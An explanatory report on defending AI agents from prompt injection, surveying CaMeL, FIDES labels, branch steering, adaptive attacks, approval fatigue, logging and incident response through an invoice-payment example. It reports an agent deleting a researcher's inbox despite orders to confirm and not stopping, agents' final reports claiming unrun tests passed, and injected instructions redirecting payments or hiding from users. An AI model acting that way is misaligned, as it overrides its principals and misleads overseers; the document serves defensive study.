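The two-model pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without seeing the notes. But the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, and a planted line there can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

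*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a DeepMind system that addresses this gap by writing the plan as a program and tracking every value in it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explain how it works.

The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model has not seen any emails or documents at this point, so an attacker who controls only those can't influence the program's steps. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.

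A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so an address that the quarantined model finds in an email still counts as coming from that email. CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's capabilities, which give a program access to a file, they describe a piece of data.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that takes the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy might allow the program to send email only to trusted addresses. If the address came from untrusted notes, the interpreter can block the call or prompt the user to approve it.

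Willison welcomed CaMeL because it doesn't depend on another model to recognise attacks. It also helps with privacy, because the privileged model receives only the user's request. A company could run the quarantined model on its own computers and never send its emails to the privileged model's supplier.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it starts. In one of their examples, a security team requires approval before anyone isolates a computer from the network. Their software looks for any route through the program that skips the approval. If it finds one, it sends a description to the privileged model, which tries to write a corrected plan.

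### The rule for labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of tracking formally and uses it in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Information-flow control, which security researchers developed in the 1970s, labels data by origin and secrecy and enforces rules on where labelled data may go.

Each piece of data has a label (*i*, *R*). The integrity *i* is either T, for trusted, or U, for untrusted. The secrecy part *R* is the set of people who may read the data. When an agent derives something new from two pieces of data, the new label combines the old ones:

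(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

Combining trusted inputs gives a trusted result (T ⊔ T = T), but any combination that includes an untrusted input (U) is untrusted. Only people who may read every input may read the result. A language model's output could depend on anything in its context window, so the output gets the combined label of everything there.

Software outside the model can check two conditions before a tool call runs:

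- **Trusted action:** the decision to make the call has integrity T, and so does every argument that the policy requires to be trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** if the call sends data with reader set *R* to a set of recipients *Q*, then *Q* ⊆ *R*, so every recipient may read the data.

The operator chooses which conditions apply to each tool. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, require a trusted action for anything consequential, but let a tool send data if either condition holds. They reason that a decision to share data is probably intentional if no untrusted text influenced it. A more cautious operator can require both conditions.

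### The invoice agent under this rule

Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay the printing firm's March invoice, and the payment tool still accepts any account number. The policy requires the decision to pay and the account number to be labeled trusted. It allows an untrusted amount up to the order's unpaid balance, because the agent can learn the amount due only from the invoice.

| Value | Source | Integrity | Who may read it | Honest invoice | Falsified invoice |
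|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Employee's request | T | Staff | Pay | Pay |
| Amount due | Invoice | U | Staff, printing firm | $1,800 | $2,300 |
| Account on the invoice | Invoice | U | Staff, printing firm | The firm's | The attacker's |
| Account on record | Supplier record | T | Staff, printing firm | The firm's | The firm's |
| Unpaid balance | Purchase order | T | Staff, printing firm | $2,400 | $2,400 |

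An agent with only one model could not pay even the honest invoice. Its context window would hold the employee's request, labelled T, and then the invoice, labelled U. Since T ⊔ U = U, any payment it requested after reading the invoice would come from an untrusted decision, and the software would refuse it.

With two models, the privileged model receives only the request and the names of variables, so its context stays at T. It writes a plan that takes the amount from the invoice and the account from the supplier record. For the honest invoice, the payment goes through because the decision and the account are both trusted and $1,800 is below the unpaid balance. If the plan had taken the account from the invoice, the software would have refused the payment even though the account number was correct, because an integrity label depends only on where a value came from.

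The falsified invoice contains the attacker's account number, an inflated amount, and a planted instruction to email other suppliers' prices to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it has no email tool and the plan has no step that sends prices. The software won't accept the attacker's account number as the payee because it is labelled U. But the plan is supposed to read the amount from the invoice, and $2,300 is within the limit, so the printing firm receives $500 too much.

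The secrecy labels matter if the agent also sends a reply. Suppose a badly written plan combines the printing firm's order with an order from one of its competitors. The allowed readers of the combined text are {staff, printing firm} ∩ {staff, competitor} = {staff}. The printing firm is not in that set, so under the permitted-flow condition the software blocks any reply to the firm that contains the text.

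The company could also require the amount to come from a trusted source. A sample policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This would prevent the $500 overpayment, but it would also block every legitimate payment whose amount came from an invoice. If its warehouse records deliveries, the company might instead have the agent pay only for goods recorded as delivered.

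All of this depends on correct labels. Suppliers' comments on purchase orders, for example, must be labeled untrusted (U). Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail at this step, and note that FIDES treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. A supplier's email is also treated as trusted if an employee pastes it into a request, because the software labels the whole request trusted (T).

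### How much work still gets done

FIDES hides a tool's result from the privileged model only if the result would lower the trust level of the model's context. The model can read a hidden result when it needs to, but its context then becomes untrusted and it can no longer take most consequential actions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an unprotected agent and none once they enforced the label policies, whether the agent used FIDES or a single model. Without those policies, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because nothing prevented the model from opening a variable and acting on its contents. An agent that separates models therefore still needs a check on each action.

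The table below shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One model, label policies enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, label policies enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Task completion averaged 84 percent across the four settings with no protection and 50 percent with FIDES. The paper's headline result, that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks, is relative to the single-model agent under the same policies, which averaged 42 percent.

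Some of this loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names of variables or opened data it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled the variables better and raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

CaMeL's results also depend heavily on the model. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports 30.9 percent for CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 61.9 percent without a defence. Its tests gave the privileged model three attempts instead of CaMeL's usual ten, but the paper puts the full system's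 rate at only about 35 percent. An operator should therefore measure the drop in task completion with the model it plans to use.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that FIDES should be compared with an agent that needs a person's approval for every consequential action, since many companies would not let an undefended agent act alone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent under that rule completed 24.3 percent of AgentDojo tasks without needing anyone's approval, while FIDES completed 50.1 percent. Labels can therefore increase how much an agent does alone at a company that already requires approvals. A company that has been running its agent without approvals would see only the loss.

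### What can still go wrong inside an approved plan

CaMeL is not designed to prevent attacks that affect only text. If an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's email, the email can make the quarantined model write a false one, and no policy check will catch it because no forbidden action takes place. The employee may then act on the false summary.

Attackers can also exploit plans that contain alternatives. Suppose the privileged model writes a plan to pay an invoice immediately if it is overdue, and otherwise hold it until the end of the month. The operator approves of both outcomes, but a supplier can choose between them by writing "overdue" on the invoice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering". The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a plan needs many alternatives because the model can't know in advance which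 pop-ups or error messages will appear. A fake button can lead the agent into a dangerous part of the plan.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built 101 tasks to measure the problem. On the 74 attacks they could run against both systems, branch steering succeeded 90.5 percent of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8 percent against the adapted CaMeL. Keeping the plan away from untrusted text gave almost no protection against this attack. The researchers then set limits in advance on the values and destinations each branch could use. No attack succeeded against this version, which kept 97 percent of its ability to do ordinary tasks. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be to apply the same account and amount checks to both branches, so that the word "overdue" could change only the payment date.

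An attacker may also learn secrets from which steps the agent takes. If a plan opens a supplier's website only when a confidential contract contains a certain clause, the website's owner can infer from the visit that the clause exists. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system. FIDES's formal guarantee covers data that a call sends directly, but not what someone can infer from the sequence of calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would forbid most outgoing calls after the agent had read anything secret.

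### Attackers who adapt to the design

No attack in AgentDojo's standard set succeeded against FIDES, but those attacks were not designed to defeat it. Narisetty and colleagues tried their adaptive attack only on Progent, the permission-rule system. The attack failed, perhaps because disguising the harmful action as routine made the agent less likely to attempt it. In the same tests, Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent. The researchers work for a company that builds this kind of defence.

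In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on ten defences. A language model revised each attack, and its only feedback was whether earlier versions had worked. With GPT-4o mini, five of the defences had kept the success rate of standard attacks close to zero. The revised attacks got past all of those five except Progent to some degree. PIGuard, a classifier, had blocked every standard attack but let 28 percent of the revised ones succeed.

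Even that exception may not be secure. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) replayed attacks that Ma and colleagues had tuned against Progent, and 10 to 12 percent succeeded. Lim, Chang and Lee had adapted Progent's code and used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to write its rules, which may explain the difference.

CaMeL and FIDES should resist attacks better than a classifier, because rewording an email can't give the quarantined model a tool or change a label from U to T. An attacker has to find a mislabelled source, a permitted action that does harm, or a mistake in the software. But the branch-steering results show that such weaknesses can exist even when the central guarantee holds.

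### Tasks that need direction from outside text

The main objection to these designs is that much useful work requires an agent to follow instructions in the text it reads. A checkout page may include an instruction to log in first. A supplier may email the company asking it to resubmit its order through a new portal, with a reference number on every line. Employees follow harmless instructions like these all day, and an agent that can't will often get stuck.

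The benchmark *AgentDyn* tests this with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan along the way and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. With GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 53 percent and Progent completed 7 percent. *AgentDyn* also reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning, so good completion rates on AgentDojo are weak evidence of performance on open-ended work.

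The zero is partly due to the set-up. The researchers told every agent to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation, so no person could approve a new step. Even with user approval, CaMeL's plan-first design would have struggled, because the privileged model can't plan for an instruction it never receives. Researchers have proposed several workarounds, each of which gives outside text a little more influence.

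#### Letting a few bits through

FIDES can pass a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list to the privileged model. If a user asks the agent to schedule any meeting requested in their emails, the quarantined model first answers whether the emails contain such a request. The privileged model uses that answer to decide whether to continue. If it continues, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, which the calendar tool receives without the privileged model reading it.

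*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies the same idea to a wider set of data types that can't hold free text. No attacks succeeded in its case studies, and the agents kept what the paper calls "non-trivial utility". An attacker can still turn a "no" into a "yes", but can't introduce an action the designer didn't list. This works well for a mailbox where most emails fall into a few categories, but it doesn't help with the new portal, which nobody listed in advance.

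#### Letting a short hint through

Twin Agent lets one model send free text to another but limits the length. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted content and follows what the Safe Agent, which has the tools, is doing. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 or 200 characters, and a detector blocks hints that look like attacks. Hu and colleagues reason that attacks on the strongest current models tend to be long, while the information needed for the next step is usually short.

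Twin Agent was tested on 232 software bugs, with a malicious instruction planted in each bug report. The undefended agent fixed 61.2 percent of the bugs and followed 97.0 percent of the planted instructions. Twin Agent fixed 62.5 percent and followed none. A strict two-model agent also followed none, but it fixed no bugs because its privileged model could get no information about the report. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed slightly more tasks overall than the undefended agent, but it completed 66.7 percent of the Slack tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for the undefended agent. Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run on the software bugs.

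The researchers then wrote attacks specifically for Twin Agent. These took over the Explore Agent every time and led the Safe Agent to carry out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 cases, or 4.7 percent. When they reran those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded, so the original successes seem to be random. An attacker who can file many bug reports could still succeed by chance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the design has no formal guarantee.

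A hint of 100 characters can also easily contain a false account number. The planted instructions in the software tests were to write or delete a file, so the tests don't show how the Safe Agent would handle a plausible but false value. If the company used Twin Agent for invoices, it would still need to take the account number from the supplier record.

#### Letting the model read, but checking the destination

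SPILLWAY lets a single model read most outside text and checks each action's target. Tools usually return an email's sender or a payment's recipient in a dedicated field, separate from the message body. SPILLWAY generally allows an action if the user named its target, or if a tool that only reads data returned the target in such a field and the target doesn't also appear in free text. Other rules remove text that looks like an instruction before the model reads it. A second model can allow some actions the check refused, but not if their target appeared in the removed text.

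Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on AgentDojo's four settings with three models. No standard attack redirected an action to an attacker's target, whereas an average of 30.5 percent did without protection. The agent completed 52.2 percent of ordinary tasks with SPILLWAY and 54.0 percent without it. Some of the removal rules match the exact format of the benchmark's attacks, which makes the attack result less impressive. But in a separate test with one model, the destination check still stopped every redirection without those rules. On *AgentDyn*, with GPT-4o mini, SPILLWAY again let no attack reach a new target, and the agent completed an average of 44.8 percent of tasks under attack.

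These are the most encouraging results for open-ended work, but they cover a narrower kind of harm. SPILLWAY doesn't prevent an agent from sending false or private content to a legitimate recipient. Anyone who writes to the supplier mailbox also supplies a sender address in a dedicated field, so the check could allow a reply to a stranger. When the researchers made the attacker the sender, SPILLWAY blocked the only attack that had worked on the undefended agent, but the test was small. They also replayed attacks that other researchers had tuned to other defences, but nobody has yet published a test with attacks tuned to SPILLWAY itself.

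#### Letting the user vouch for the text

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. The agent is given the label policies and can ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which changes its label from untrusted (U) to trusted (T). If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks with no human help, 9 percentage points more than FIDES. But endorsing a text is riskier than approving a single action, because it makes everything in the text trusted, including any line the user overlooked.

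#### Dividing the work by task

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs, with restrictions to suit each one. The company could use a fixed plan for ordinary invoices, let a quarantined model sort the remaining mail into categories, and send unusual requests to an employee. An employee would then spend a few minutes on the new portal, but a supplier's email could not direct the agent to a website that nobody had checked.

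Results from Ma and colleagues support dividing the work this way. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the content said than when the user named the action and left only details, such as the amount, to the content. An agent without a fixed plan is therefore easiest to manipulate on the tasks that are hardest to fit into one.

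## Asking a person first, and noticing when an agent has been turned

When a company sends its agent's unusual requests to an employee, that employee serves as a boundary. This works only if software outside the model holds the action until the employee answers. Telling the model to ask first is much weaker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to.

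### When approval works

Approval protects best when the action is rare and hard to undo, and when the approver sees the action itself instead of the agent's account of it. A payment to a supplier's new bank account is a good candidate, because suppliers seldom change banks and the company may never recover money sent to a criminal. A reply confirming that an invoice has arrived is a poor candidate, because the company may send dozens a day and can correct a mistake with another email.

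An agent's account is a poor basis for approval even when nobody has attacked the agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions, but some reports also made claims the log didn't support. One said all tests had passed when the agent had run none. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done.

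A person who sees the true action may still not know enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's original instruction.

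The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
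| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The advantage of the last display over the full log could be due to chance. Volunteers took at least twice as long with the fuller displays as with the short description, which is manageable for a company making two payments a week but perhaps not for one making two hundred a day. Volunteers with the best display still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, so approval shouldn't replace a cap on payments.

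### Why approval becomes a habit

Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of such requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may pay more attention to a plan because it describes the whole job, but they may also reject one because they prefer another approach.

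Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands overall. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

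The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than real users, but that alone would not explain why they got worse as the session went on. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45 percent of unsafe requests when shown only a short description, but half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Real approvers, like Anthropic's testers, see mostly safe requests.

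Anthropic replaced most of the permission prompts because they required users to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and because many users were already avoiding them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because a classifier can miss things too.

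Other evidence points to habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in their earliest reviews to 42.4 percent in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. Better code could explain part of this. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent's actions go through automatically. In 31, the prompt had not made the action's effect clear, for instance because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

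Setting rules in advance reduces the number of prompts only if people choose rules that don't ask them each time. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that attempted seven actions beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions. People who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of these. Another group could set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67 percent.

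The company should therefore let software settle the clear cases and send an employee only the exceptions. It also shouldn't turn repeated approvals into a permanent permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

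### Whether the final answer reveals an attack

When an agent acts without asking, its user often sees only the final answer. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how often that answer would reveal a successful attack, testing four models on 949 pairs of ordinary and planted tasks from AgentDojo. Whenever an agent carried out the planted task, another model judged whether the final answer disclosed it. Human reviewers largely agreed with these judgements. The table gives the results for an attack that the researchers designed to stay hidden, used against agents with no added defence.

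| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded and left no trace in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% |

Between 47 and 80 percent of the successful attacks were therefore invisible in the answer. For an older attack not designed to stay hidden, the share was 50 to 83 percent. The share depends heavily on the attack, though, and more than nine in ten successes of another attack were visible in Llama's answers. Defences made successful attacks rarer but did not make the remaining ones easier to see. When software checked each of Qwen3's tool calls against the user's task, only 11.2 percent of attacks succeeded, but nearly all of those were invisible in the answer.

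All four models are well behind the current ones, so these shares may not apply to a new agent. A user may also notice a problem the answer doesn't mention. Qwen3 completed 90 percent of its ordinary tasks without an attack and 35 percent under this one, so the requested work was often missing or wrong.

People often fail to notice that an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, with agents that the researchers had compromised. When the only warning came at the start, 8.6 percent noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted their work raised this to 25 percent. It helped most when the output was easy to check, raising detection from 6 to 40 percent for a cover letter but only from 9 to 15 percent for email. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more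 because it had shown them warnings.

Giving people more to inspect doesn't reliably help either. Dziemian and colleagues consider tool logs too long and complex for users to inspect effectively. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly improved their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people programming with an agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects. Software should do the routine comparisons, such as checking an account number against the supplier's record, and leave people to investigate the mismatches.

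### What to record

To trace an action back to the text behind it, the operator needs a record that the agent can't edit. The software that runs the tools should write it, because that software handles the actual requests and results. The record should include:

- every text that entered the context window, with its source, its time of arrival and an exact copy
- every tool call, with its arguments, its result and the account it used, including calls that software refused
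- every change to the agent's memory, standing instructions, tools or permissions
- every approval, with the name of the approver and a copy of what the approver saw

The record also has to connect these entries. In the system that Hossain and colleagues built, a file that an agent creates inherits the history of everything the agent used to create it. This overstates some connections, since the agent may have ignored part of what it read, but it keeps sensitive origins on record. If the record is incomplete, the system reports the result as unknown and blocks the action. In testing, the system detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations.

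A complete record can show which texts were present and where a value first appeared, but it can't prove which sentence caused a tool call. An investigator can test a suspect text by rerunning the task in a sandbox with and without it, several times each because a model's output varies. The operator should keep records for at least as long as the agent keeps memories, since a planted note may take effect weeks after the email containing it arrived.

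### When and how to stop the agent

Some signs justify stopping an agent before anyone knows the cause. These include an attempt to use a tool or contact a recipient that the task doesn't explain, a payment detail that conflicts with the company's records, a change to memory or instructions that nobody authorised, and an effort to get around a block. A single refused call may be an ordinary mistake, so the operator can set a threshold for refused calls. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that works unattended should stop instead, because there may be nobody to approve its actions. The invoice agent can have a low threshold, since a false alarm usually delays a few payments at most.

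The stop control has to work from outside the agent, because a typed command to stop is just more text in its context window. The operator should first halt the agent's process and hold any queued payments, unsent emails and scheduled jobs, which could otherwise go ahead after the agent has stopped.

Next, the operator disables the agent's account, ends its open sessions and revokes its tokens, including any that it could use to obtain new ones. Some services accept a revoked token until it expires, so the operator may also need to block the account at each service. The operator also needs to replace any password or key that the agent could read, even if the log shows no sign that it leaked. The operator should also look for access that the agent created for somebody else, such as a mail-forwarding rule, a shared folder or a new user account, because it will still work after the agent's own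 credentials are gone.

### Clearing what the agent stored

The operator should copy the agent's memory, files and context window for the investigation before deleting anything. Nobody should ask the agent to clean up after itself, since the text that manipulated it may still be influencing it.

The safest repair is to restore the memory and instruction files from a copy made before the agent first read the suspect text. Without such a copy, the operator should delete every note the agent has written since then, because later notes may repeat the false claim in different words. This loses some useful notes, but the agent can rebuild them from trusted records. The operator also has to check shared documents, retrieval databases, tool descriptions and the memories of any agents that received messages from this one. Finally, the operator must remove the original email from the mailbox the agent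 searches, or the agent could find it again.

The agent should restart with new credentials and an empty context window. The operator can use a sandbox to rerun the tasks that went wrong and see whether the behaviour returns. Even if it doesn't, the store may still be contaminated, so the operator should keep reviewing payments more closely for a while.

### One altered payment

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent request exceptions to the rule that payments go only to the account on record. An attacker sends the printing firm's March invoice for $1,800 with a different account number. The agent requests the payment and explains that the invoice matches the order and the firm has updated its bank details. An approver who saw only that explanation would probably agree. The approval screen should show this instead:

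| Item | What the approver should see |
|---|---|
| Company rule | "Pay suppliers only at the account on record." |
| Exact action | Pay $1,800 tonight to the account ending 4471 |
| Conflict | The printing firm's account on record ends 0926 |
| Source of the new number | A PDF attached to an email from an address the firm has not used before |
| Consequence | The money goes to an account nobody has verified, and the bank may be unable to recover it |
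| Evidence | Links to the email, the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record |

Software should fill in every line from the company's systems and the log, and mark anything it can't establish as unknown. The approver then phones the printing firm at the number in the supplier's record, not the one on the invoice. If the firm confirms the change, an employee updates the record. Any approval covers only this invoice, amount and account, so the software must ask again if any of them changes.

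Now suppose the approver skips the phone call and approves the payment, and two weeks later the printing firm asks why nobody has paid it. The company contacts its bank at once, stops the agent and revokes its access. It uses the log to trace the payment to the account number, then to the PDF and the email that carried it. A search for the number finds a second queued payment and a note in the agent's memory that gives 4471 as the firm's new account. The company cancels the payment, removes the email, and restores the memory from a copy made before the email arrived. It also checks every other payment that the same person approved without a call.

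## Deciding how much to restrict an agent

Every boundary around the invoice agent has a drawback, such as taking up an employee's time or delaying payment to a new supplier. A rough estimate of the losses that boundaries prevent can help the company decide which ones are worth using. In the example below, every figure is illustrative except the two attack success rates.

### Expected losses for the invoice agent

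Suppose the agent reads 24,000 messages a year, 0.1 percent of them are hostile, and a successful attack costs $500,000 without boundaries and $5,000 with them. That makes 24 attacks a year. On the Gray Swan benchmark in July, a single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The expected annual loss is the number of attacks times the success rate times the loss from each success.

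| | Claude Opus 5 (0.2%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 24 | 24 |
| Expected successes per year | 0.048 | 0.74 |
| Chance of at least one success in a year, if attacks are independent | 5% | 53% |
| Expected annual loss without boundaries | $24,000 | $372,000 |
| Expected annual loss with boundaries | $240 | $3,720 |

Choosing the more resistant model cuts the expected loss by a factor of about 15, while the boundaries cut it by a factor of 100, so the company would expect to lose less using Sol with boundaries than using Opus 5 without them.

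The company can also be more confident in the boundaries, because its own payment software enforces them, whereas the success rates come from a test whose attacks may not resemble the ones the mailbox receives. In Anthropic's September coding test, the strongest attacker succeeded in 18 percent of attempts against Opus 5 even with probes on. If the 24 attacks on the mailbox worked that often, the expected loss would be about $2.2 million a year without boundaries and $22,000 with them.

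The share of hostile messages is the hardest number to estimate, and every loss in the table is proportional to it. If 1 percent of messages were hostile, the losses would be ten times as large. The company could start by counting the phishing emails and false invoices that its staff caught last year, although this would miss the ones that fooled them.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the 24 attacks as single attempts by people who don't learn from the results, but a real attacker can revise a message that fails and reuse one that works. On the same benchmark, allowing fifteen attempts instead of one raised the success rate tenfold for Opus 5 and more than sixfold for Sol.

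Attacks may also succeed or fail together. Suppose all 24 messages are copies of one text, and there is a 0.2 percent chance that they all work and otherwise none do. The expected loss without boundaries is still $24,000, but the company now has a 1 in 500 chance of losing $12 million in a year. Even with each loss limited to $5,000, the 24 attacks would cost $120,000 if they all succeeded, so the company also needs a limit on total losses.

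An average loss can hide a disaster in the same way. If 99 successful attacks cost nothing and the hundredth costs $50 million, the average is $500,000. A company with $20 million in reserves can't survive that hundredth attack, so it should look at the worst outcome as well as the average. David C recommends judging impact by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Like fire insurance, a boundary that rules out bankruptcy can be worth more than the average loss it prevents.

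However, the calculation leaves out the work that the limits stop the agent from doing. Suppose the limits send 5 percent of messages to an employee who spends ten minutes on each and costs $40 an hour. That comes to $8,000 a year, or $18,000 if maintaining the rules costs another $10,000. With Sol, the limits are clearly worth it because they prevent an expected loss of about $368,000. With Opus 5, they prevent about $23,800, which leaves a margin of less than $6,000. If they diverted 9 percent of messages instead of 5, they would cost more than they saved on average.

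### The case against heavy restriction

As models get harder to manipulate, the same boundary prevents less expected loss but remains just as much of a burden. In Anthropic's July tests, Opus 5 was harder to manipulate than Opus 4.8. A company that builds elaborate restrictions now may still be burdened by them when it no longer needs them.

One reply is that every model still fails sometimes. Dziemian (2026) stresses in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that all 13 models in Gray Swan's competition failed at least once. But those models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about the trend. Stronger evidence is that a stronger attacker overturned Opus 5's good July result in coding within six weeks, and that Opus 5.5 handles pasted text worse than its predecessors.

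Companies may also give better agents more to do. If attacks become a tenth as likely to work but each success costs the company ten times as much, the expected loss stays the same. A company can start with tight limits and loosen them as evidence accumulates, but it may never recover a lost payment.

#### Lost usefulness

Some proposed restrictions would prevent much of the work that makes agents useful. David C describes a simple rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose information it is processing. A supplier can't queue payments at the company, so under this rule the invoice agent couldn't do so after reading a supplier's email. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the proposal's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Designs that keep untrusted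 text away from decisions also complete fewer tasks in many tests.

The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar problem with permissions that last for only one task. Agents are appealing largely because they can do recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and somebody would have to renew the agent's access each time.

How much usefulness a company loses by restricting an agent depends on where it sets the limit. A supplier is allowed to submit an invoice for an order but not to make payments. The company's payment limits leave the agent with little more power than the supplier has, yet the agent can still handle most invoices.

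Weak security can also prevent useful work. The America First Policy Institute, a US policy group, reports that many organisations cite the lack of strong security standards as a reason to delay or abandon agents. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also warned that unchecked security risks could curb adoption. This suggests that organisations want assurance before they use agents, but it doesn't show that any particular restriction would provide it.

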